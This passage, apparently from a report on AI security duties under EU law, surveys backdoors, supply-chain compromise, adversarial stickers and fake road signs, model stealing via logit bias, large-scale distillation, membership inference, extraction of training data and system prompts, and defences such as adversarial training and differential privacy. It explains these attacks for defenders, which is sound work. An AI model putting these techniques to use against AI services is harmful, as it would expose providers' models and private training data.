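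Small providers have strong reason to put conventional security ahead of searching models for backdoors. Cancelling an exposed key takes minutes and would have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM at the start, while a backdoor search requires specialist skills and gives an uncertain answer. ENISA's 2021 catalogue supports this priority, since most of its controls are conventional.

But incident reports are a biased sample. Malware leaves files and network traffic that investigators can find, whereas a backdoor in the weights may leave only an occasional odd decision. If someone had used one to get a few applicants shortlisted, probably nobody would have reported it. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such backdoors are rare.

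The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to separate conventional attacks from AI-specific ones. An intruder with full control of a company's repositories could alter a model's weights as easily as its code. In October, the intruder on LiteLLM's internal systems used a conventional method but was mainly looking for tokens that give access to AI models. Some attacks on a model's behaviour, such as prompt injection, require only written text and no gradients.

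Article 15 requires measures to suit the risks and circumstances, so a provider can reasonably spend the first weeks on keys, packages and file formats, as long as it then assesses model poisoning too.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The EU regulates these ordinary weaknesses in the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The law applies to AI products whether or not they are high-risk, and its main obligations fall on the manufacturer. If the CV company sells a program that employers install, it is both a manufacturer under this law and a provider under the AI Act. If it only offers the sorter through a website, the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not apply, because it covers online services mainly as parts of a product. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts some products that have their own security rules,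 including medical devices.

The manufacturer must first assess the product's cybersecurity risks, considering how people will use it, in what environment and for how long. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to take the results into account from planning through maintenance, and to keep the assessment in the technical documentation. These requirements are close to what ETSI asks for in a threat model, but they are legally binding.

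Article 13 also requires due diligence on components from other parties, including free software. The law largely exempts people who publish free software without any commercial purpose, so a hobbyist who uploads a model usually has no duties under it. The company that builds a product on it therefore has to check the model.

Manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. It must include at least the top-level dependencies (the packages that the product uses directly). In March 2026, a company with such a list could have checked within minutes whether any of its products contained LiteLLM 1.82.7. The list would not have shown Trivy, which LiteLLM used to build its package but did not include in it. The law's definition does not mention model weights, so a careful provider would add the base model, its source and its hash.

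Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the product regularly, and give outsiders a way to report problems. It must normally do this for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. These duties suit ordinary software better than learned models, because a company that discovers a backdoor in its base model may have to choose another model and repeat the fine-tuning and testing.

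The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. Reports go to ENISA and a national response team.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of the problem |
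| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

An incident counts as severe if, among other things, it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on users' systems. A company that had shipped the October version of LiteLLM inside its own product would very probably have had to report it. It would have had only a day to send the early warning, which is hard without a list of components.

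The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act starts to apply to Annex III uses such as CV sorting. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer's procedures meet the act's rules on handling vulnerabilities, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

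That last condition prevents a provider from relying on conventional security alone. The law's recitals state that the risk assessment for such a system should cover AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A CV-sorting company with a complete list of packages and a tested update process would still have to show how it addressed a possible backdoor in its base model. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements also still apply, so the company would need separate evidence that the sorter ranks honest applicants correctly.

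## Stickers on a stop sign: adversarial examples

Attackers who poison training data or a pre-trained model usually have to act before the developer finishes building the system. An attacker who uses an adversarial example changes only the finished system's input. The best-known demonstration of this attack used black and white stickers on a stop sign.

### The road-sign experiment

By 2017, researchers could alter a digital image so that a classifier misread it. Many of these changes were too faint for a camera to pick up, and some altered the background as well as the object. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, formally published in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested whether an attack could work on a real sign as the distance, angle and light changed.

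The team trained two classifiers. The first, trained on the 17 most common signs in a US dataset, classified 91% of test images correctly. The second, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in for the German ones, reached 95.7%. The team had full access to both models, which makes this a white-box attack.

A computer program then designed the stickers by placing a candidate pattern on many photographs of a stop sign and adjusting it until the classifier labelled the sign as a speed limit in as many of them as possible. At first the pattern could cover the whole sign, but a penalty concentrated it where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then confined the stickers to those places and shaped them to look like graffiti, which most drivers ignore. The program also favoured colours that a printer can reproduce.

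For the stationary tests, the team photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen for the altered sign and the right answer for an ordinary sign under the same conditions.

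| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers that look like graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of these successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at an angle of 15 degrees, the US classifier gave "speed limit 45" 39% confidence and "stop" 30%. The researchers had also cropped each photograph by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers produced the chosen answer about 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the German one, although both classifiers still failed to recognise a stop sign in at least 90% of cases.

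A car's camera images aren't cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the whole scene before naming it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, a 2017 reply by other researchers, states its main finding in its title. Eykholt and colleagues then improved their method and reported that it could fool YOLO, a widely used detector. They never claimed to have fooled a car on the market. According to Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (2017), they wrote that the attack would most likely not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars.

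### Tests on commercial vehicles

That prediction was mostly right for hiding signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands and tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from them. They reproduced three published attacks, including the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool publicly available detectors and hoped they would also fool the cars.

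Only 2 of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car worked (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to another model. But both worked in all three runs against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and one used the 2018 method. A manufacturer therefore can't infer from the low average that its own model is safe.

Wang and colleagues think a memory feature explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory, even if the sign then disappeared for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past its position. A fake sign therefore has to work only once on such a car, whereas stickers that hide a real sign have to work every time the car might detect it.

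Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign, and stickers have a 90% chance of hiding it each time. If the chances are independent, the probability that the stickers hide the sign all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of fooling the car each time would fool it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks the team tried, while the car that failed had it. But memory does make fake signs a greater concern. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), lead author Ningfei Wang called faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected" and said an attacker would need only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer.

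Fake signs were much more effective in a later test. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but register as traffic signs. They drove two production vehicles past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement. In 97% of runs, the dashboard or central screen showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist. Only 21% of the 121 people in a user study thought they saw a real sign in such pictures.

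The vehicle test recorded only what appeared on the screen, not whether the car would have braked. In a separate simulation, a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials. Errors in one component do not always affect the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were included. But it also cites printed patches on the road that made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

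Some attacks on cameras do not depend on machine learning. A stereo camera estimates distance by matching points between two images. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black and white stripes can disrupt this process. The underlying study, *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026), made obstacles appear to one commercial camera up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework.

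The stripes fooled three deep-learning models and two conventional matching algorithms, so this vulnerability might not count as AI-specific under the replacement test that Nolte and colleagues propose. A team looking only for AI-specific attacks could miss it.

### How small changes add up

Stickers change a small area a great deal. Most research on adversarial examples instead spreads a very small change over the whole image, which is easier to define and measure. The attacker starts with an input *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly, and looks for a change *d* such that

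*f(x + d)* ≠ *f(x)*, with no element of *d* larger than *e*.

The limit *e* represents how much the attacker can change, for example without anyone noticing.

A linear model shows why a small *e* can be enough. Its input might be a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the image "stop sign" if the total is positive and something else if it is negative.

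Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.03, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Each pixel then lowers the total by only 0.0015, but together they lower it by

784 × 0.05 × 0.03 ≈ 1.18.

The image's score falls from 1 to −0.18, and the model no longer recognises a stop sign, even though no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.04. The attack is stronger on larger images. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, it would shift the score by about 4.7.

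*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them. A network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient to find which way to change each pixel. The "fast gradient sign method" calculates the gradient once and changes every pixel by *e* in the direction that increases the network's error. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

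The road-sign attack used a similar search, but it needed one pattern that would work in many photographs. In slightly simplified notation, the program looked for the *d* that minimised

λ‖*M·d*‖ + *P* + average of *J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·d)), y\*)*.

The mask *M* confines the change to the chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets how heavily the program penalises a large change. *P* penalises colours that are hard to print. For each photograph *xᵢ*, *Tᵢ* turns and scales the pattern to match the sign, and *J* measures how far the classifier's answer is from the attacker's target, *y\**.

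### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to include such attacks in the training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expressed this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |*d*| ≤ *e* of *L(θ, x + d, y)* ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the error. The inner part finds the permitted change to each training image that increases the error the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on those altered images, and the two alternate throughout training.

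This makes training require more computation. If the inner search takes ten steps, each update requires about eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. The inner search is also only approximate for a neural network, so a better search may find damaging changes that the training missed.

RobustBench, a public benchmark, compares models trained this way by testing them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. According to RobustBench, researchers have written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, but it is still unclear which methods really work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. The table gives the results for the most robust model in each test.

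| Test | Largest change allowed | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.8% | 62.12% | 91% |

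All four records date from 2024, and the leaderboard had no newer models when Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026. On ImageNet, even the best model misclassifies almost four in ten images under attack, although the attacker may change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A high score also applies only to the kind of change tested. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard using several other measures of the size of a change, and reports that this exposed failures that a single score conceals. Stickers fall outside the limits in the table, because a white sticker on a red sign changes the pixels beneath it by far more than 8 steps, so a manufacturer who wants evidence about stickers has to test them directly.

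### Randomised smoothing

AutoAttack can show that a model fails, but a model that withstands it might still fail against a better attack. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The final answer is the class the model chooses most often.

This works because a small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the vote can't change much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turned this idea into a formula for the radius *R* within which the answer cannot change:

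*R* = (*s*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* is the probability that the model picks the winning class for a noisy copy, and *pB* is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose *s* is 0.5, *pA* is 0.99 and *pB* is 0.01. Φ⁻¹ then gives 2.326 and −2.326, so

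*R* = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The radius measures the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing 784 pixels by 0.03 each gives a length of 0.03 × √784 = 0.84, so the certificate covers the attack in the linear example.

The certificate covers much less on a larger image. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them would move each by less than one brightness step. The certificate also gives little protection against stickers. In a greyscale image, turning two pixels from black to white is a change of length 1.41, which is outside the radius.

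Rotating or blurring an image can also exceed the radius, even though the image still shows the same thing. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes such guarantees in general terms, as tied to a chosen measure of distance and kind of noise. It extends the method to attackers who change training labels by choosing a different measure and noise. No single measure of distance can cover everything an attacker might do to a road sign.

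A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. If the model confidently mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement, the certificate guarantees that same wrong answer. Each certificate covers a single image, so a provider can report what share of test images had a certain radius but cannot promise that radius for the next image.

The developer also has to estimate *pA* from a sample. If the model classifies all 1,000 noisy copies the same way, the developer can say with 99.9% confidence only that *pA* is at least about 99.3%. Classifying those copies takes 1,000 times as much computation as classifying the image once. Adding more noise doesn't necessarily increase the radius, because the model may then classify the image less accurately. If doubling *s* to 1 reduced *pA* to 0.8 and raised *pB* to 0.2, the radius would shrink to 0.84.

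### Why many published defences failed

Many defences seemed strong because their developers had tested them against attackers who didn't know about them. Some only made the gradient useless, which stopped the usual attacks, but the adversarial examples still existed.

Suppose a developer protects the linear model by rounding every pixel to the nearest 0.1. Most tiny changes disappear in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. The model would seem nearly immune in a standard test.

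An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it and use the weights as before. A pixel that moves from 0.40 to 0.43 still rounds to 0.4, so the change has no effect. But a pixel that moves from 0.44 to 0.47 now rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the rounding enlarges the change from 0.03 to 0.1. If the brightness values are spread evenly, about three pixels in ten cross a rounding boundary, and the average shift is again 0.03 per pixel. The score falls by about 1.18, as it did without the defence.

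Attackers can get round other defences in similar ways. If a defence adds random noise, they can average the gradient over many tries. If it hides the gradient completely, they can design the attack on a substitute model, as Wang and colleagues did for the cars. An attack tailored to a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

Developers often find it hard to attack their own work convincingly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and found that many of the defences still failed. RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts, partly to exclude defences that only block the gradient, and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks that lower a model's score. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and by nature cannot be standardised.

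Researchers still publish new defences without this kind of test. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that interfere with the camera signals of self-driving systems, and states that its tests assumed attackers who did not know about the detector. It argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which would be difficult to produce amid background noise. That may be true, but it is untested, and a provider who used the detector would be relying on it.

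### Whether robustness costs accuracy

In practice, robust models are less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the average robust model trailed the best ordinary model by between 7.7 and 29.5 percentage points, depending on the test. This is partly because the robust models use weaker architectures. When Bunzel compared only models with the same architecture, the average gap was still 4 to 14 points. Papers on robustness rarely report this comparison, so a buyer may not notice the loss of accuracy.

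Researchers disagree about whether making a model robust must reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. One argument that it must comes from the linear example, in which the model combines many faint clues. Together these clues may be very informative, but an attacker can reverse them all at once. A robust model has to rely on fewer, stronger clues, so it loses information that would have helped it with unaltered images.

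Others argue that it should be possible to build a classifier that is both accurate and robust, because a tiny change in brightness does not alter what a picture shows, and people come fairly close to being both. They attribute the gap to current training methods or too little data. Bunzel's figures give this view some support. The gap has narrowed over time, and two robust models outperformed the ordinary models matched to them, but both margins were below half a point and one of the matches was only approximate.

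A provider can leave the theoretical question open, because the robust models available now do lose accuracy on unaltered images. It is more useful to compare that loss with the accuracy gained under attack. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 99.5% of unaltered images and always wrong under attack, while a robust one is right on 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones, as on CIFAR-10. If every error does equal harm, the robust model is the better choice only when more than about 7% of all images are attacks. Few systems face that many, but an error that an attacker chooses may do much more harm than an ordinary one.

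### What "appropriate" can mean for an incomplete defence

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity. For image recognition, this can't mean immunity to adversarial examples, because no known method provides it. It also can't mean the highest robustness score, because that could make a system worse for the people it serves. Cars come mainly under EU vehicle-approval rules instead of Article 15, but providers of other image-recognition systems face the same trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

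To attack a program that looks for tumours in hospital scans, someone would need access to the scans and a reason to alter them, while every lost point of accuracy affects patients. The provider could reasonably focus on protecting the scans on their way to the program and keep the more accurate model. By contrast, wanted people have an obvious reason to fool a system that searches for them in camera footage. Eykholt and colleagues cite an earlier attack that fooled face recognition with patterns printed on glasses frames. The provider of such a search system might be justified in accepting some loss of accuracy to make it harder to fool, as long as this did not lead to too many false matches.

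The choice of measure can also make a model look better than it is. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy with and without an attack, and that the result depends on the accuracy metric. A poor model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 50% loses fewer percentage points than the CIFAR-10 record holder, which falls from 93.6% to 75.28%. A provider should therefore report both accuracy figures, not just the difference.

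Testing the whole system is often more informative than testing on single photographs. *AdROD* (2026) judged a defence against stickers by whether a simulated car stopped before the line, on or slightly beyond it, or not at all. High speed could prevent one version of the defence from activating because the sign appeared in too few frames, a problem that single photographs would not have revealed.

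A car could also compare signs with a map, or require several detections before it remembers a sign. Requiring more detections would make fake signs harder to use but real signs easier to hide, so the manufacturer would have to test for both attacks.

A provider's documentation should therefore state which changes to the input the provider considered, how large they were and why an attacker might be able to make them. It should also give test results with and without an attack, and record what the testers knew about the defence and how long they had to break it.

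## Extracting training data and copying models: confidentiality attacks

In a confidentiality attack, an attacker learns something secret from a model's answers, even though those answers may all be correct. The attacker may want the data that trained the model, the model itself, or the hidden instructions that tell it how to behave. Article 15(5) of the AI Act does not distinguish between these targets. In 2024, researchers showed that an attacker could extract part of a commercial model for a few dollars through the same interface its customers used.

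### One layer for twelve dollars

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of several OpenAI models through the company's API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text and receive answers. OpenAI and Google both sold this kind of access to their leading models but had published almost nothing about the models' internal structure.

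To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far, *p*, into a list of *h* numbers, *g(p)*. The last layer is a matrix *W* that turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

*z = W·g(p)*.

The list of scores is much longer than the list it comes from. One version of Llama, an open model, has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but an *h* of only 4,096. The scores can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways. Once an attacker has collected the scores for enough different prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals *h*, the model's width. On Pythia 1.4B, another open model, the count of independent sets stopped rising at 2,048. The same calculation gives *W*, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

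OpenAI's interface showed only the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. However, customers could also raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a certain word, and they could use this "logit bias" to work out the scores of the other tokens.

Suppose "the" has a score of 12 and "zebra" has a score of −3, far too low to appear in the top five. The attacker adds 20 to "zebra", which now leads "the" by 5, so it was originally 15 points behind. One query can compare four tokens with the leader this way. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens therefore takes 12,500 queries per prompt, or roughly 26 million in total for a model with a width of 2,048.

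| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct. To protect the weights, the team did not extract the full layer of the last three models, and it deleted the data it had collected. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

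Carlini and colleagues discuss several such changes, each of which makes the service less useful to honest customers. A company can remove the logit bias, which some customers use to control a model's output. It can forbid queries that combine the bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it. Even without log-probabilities, an attacker can adjust the bias until a token just becomes the model's first choice, then work out the token's score from that bias. A company could also add a little noise to the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is.

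The stolen layer had no immediate practical use, and the team saw no obvious way to reach the layers behind it. The result matters more for threat modelling, because the leak came from two convenience features that looked harmless, and another group discovered it independently at about the same time. A provider who reviews only the model's answers, and not every interface option, could miss such a leak.

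### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor may be able to copy a model without any of its parameters by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The copy won't match the original on every input, but it may be nearly as good at the tasks the copier cares about.

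In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
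| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

In some prompts, the attackers asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, because such reasoning is valuable training material. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

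The companies bought access from resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, about as many as a busy programmer might make in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts. It has since tightened checks on the types of account that resellers exploited most, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

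These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and also used the report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic described its evidence, including technical data that it traced to particular researchers, but outsiders cannot check most of it. The false accounts are easier to condemn than the distillation itself, and Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

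The main lesson for a smaller provider is that nobody can sell a model's answers and fully prevent customers from learning from them. The company behind the CV sorter could slow down anyone copying the model by showing employers a ranking without numerical scores, but it should still assume in its threat model that someone can build a rough copy.

### What an attacker can learn about the training data

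Membership inference is the least ambitious attack on training data. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. Even this can cause harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a patient's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Membership inference attacks work because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and other researchers trained many substitute models on similar data, some with the record in question and some without. They measured how confident each group was about the record, then checked which group the target model resembled more. Comparing models record by record matters because some records are easy for any model, even one that wasn't trained on them.

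Model inversion reconstructs information about training data that the attacker does not have. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated this in 2015 on a face-recognition model. They started with a blank image and repeatedly changed it to raise the model's confidence that it showed a particular named person. The result was a recognisable likeness, though not a copy of any one training photograph.

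Language models can also repeat parts of their training text word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. Eventually the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data, including people's contact details. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages.

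ChatGPT rarely repeated its training text in ordinary conversation, so a developer who tested it only with typical questions would have underestimated the risk of extraction. Removing duplicates from the training data helps, because models memorise repeated passages far more readily, but it doesn't protect a passage that the model memorised after seeing it once.

Hidden instructions are often easier to obtain than training data. Many companies adapt a general model by putting a "system prompt" before each user's text, which might tell a CV assistant how to weigh a degree against experience. Because these instructions are part of the model's input, a user may be able to get the model to repeat them. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists prompts among the components that researchers have already stolen, along with the procedure for choosing each word based on the model's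 scores for possible words. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. Following this advice means keeping passwords and access rules out of the prompt, so that a leak does little harm.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

Researchers used to judge membership inference by how often the attacker guessed correctly on an equal mix of members and non-members. But an attack that is right only 51% of the time might still identify 2% of the records with certainty and guess at random on the rest, which would be a serious breach for the people in that 2%.

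The example below compares two attacks on the CV sorter. The attacker has a list of 100,000 people and wants to find the 1,000 whose records the company used for training.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (members it identifies) | 60% | 20% |
| False-positive rate (non-members it wrongly accuses) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy on an equal mix | 75% | About 60% |
| Members identified in the list | 600 | 200 |
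| Non-members wrongly accused | 9,900 | 99 |

Attack A has the better average, but only about 6% of the people it picks out were in the training data. For Attack B, the figure is 67%, so the attacker can act on the result. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By this measure, the paper's own attack was about ten times as strong as earlier ones.

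Membership inference attacks have mostly performed poorly in tests on large language models. Duan and colleagues (2024) reported that existing methods barely beat random guessing on models trained on a large public collection of text. One likely reason is that these models are trained on most passages only once or a few times. Hayes and colleagues (2025) then tried the more compute-intensive approach with substitute models on language models of up to one billion parameters. The attack beat chance, but under realistic conditions it ranked a random passage from the training data above a random passage from outside it less than 70% of the time.

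This should reassure the CV company only slightly, because it fine-tunes its model on a small set of records, probably over several passes, which tends to leave stronger traces of each record in the model. The company would have to test its own model and include unusual CVs in the test, since models often memorise outliers more than typical examples.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy requires that a training procedure produce nearly the same distribution of models whether or not any one record is in the data. This puts a mathematical limit on how much any attack, including those not yet invented, can reveal about whether a particular record was used.

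Let *M* be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M(D)* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M(D′)* is in *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The other term, δ (delta), allows a tiny probability that the limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

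The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the models that would lead the attacker to conclude that a certain applicant's record was in the data. If the record was there, the probability of landing in *S* is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of members. In the example above, the attacker would wrongly label 99 people as members to find two or three actual members.

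| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At an ε of 8, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so the 99.97% comes from applying the definition with the two datasets swapped. Researchers often report results at this ε, and such models may resist every known attack quite well, but the formal guarantee ensures almost no protection at a 0.1% false-positive rate. If a provider writes "trained with differential privacy" in the technical documentation without giving ε and δ, an inspector learns very little about the strength of the guarantee.

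The inspector also needs to know what counts as one record. If an applicant sent three CVs and the guarantee covers each CV separately with an ε of 1, the applicant's overall ε is 3, and the attacker's limit rises from 0.27% to about 2%.

Differential privacy does not prevent model copying, because it is designed to preserve the general patterns that a copier wants. It also does not hide a system prompt, which is not part of the training data.

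### The cost in accuracy

The standard method for training a neural network with differential privacy first calculates how each example would adjust the model's parameters and shrinks any adjustment above a fixed limit. It then sums the adjustments and adds enough random noise to hide what any single example contributed. The noise also prevents the model from learning some of what it should, especially about rare cases, and training usually needs more computation.

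De and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy on the small photos of CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 and no outside data. Ordinary models trained on the same photos exceed 95%. The loss was much smaller when they fine-tuned a model already trained on other images. With the same ε, it scored 86.7% on ImageNet, about four percentage points below the best ordinary model of the time. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning images, not those used in the earlier training.

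In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2. Google found no sign of memorised text when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training passages. By Google's own comparison, the model was about as capable as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences has much weaker protection.

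The CV company could therefore start from an ordinary pretrained model and fine-tune it privately on the hiring records. This would protect its applicants, but not the people whose data went into the base model, and accuracy would fall moderately. The company should also check accuracy separately for small groups of applicants, because the noise tends to affect them most, and a CV sorter that ranks a minority less accurately may discriminate against it.

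### When a model counts as anonymous

These measurements matter because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. A company can store and sell an anonymous trained model without treating the model itself as personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data because they contain only numerical relationships between fragments of text.

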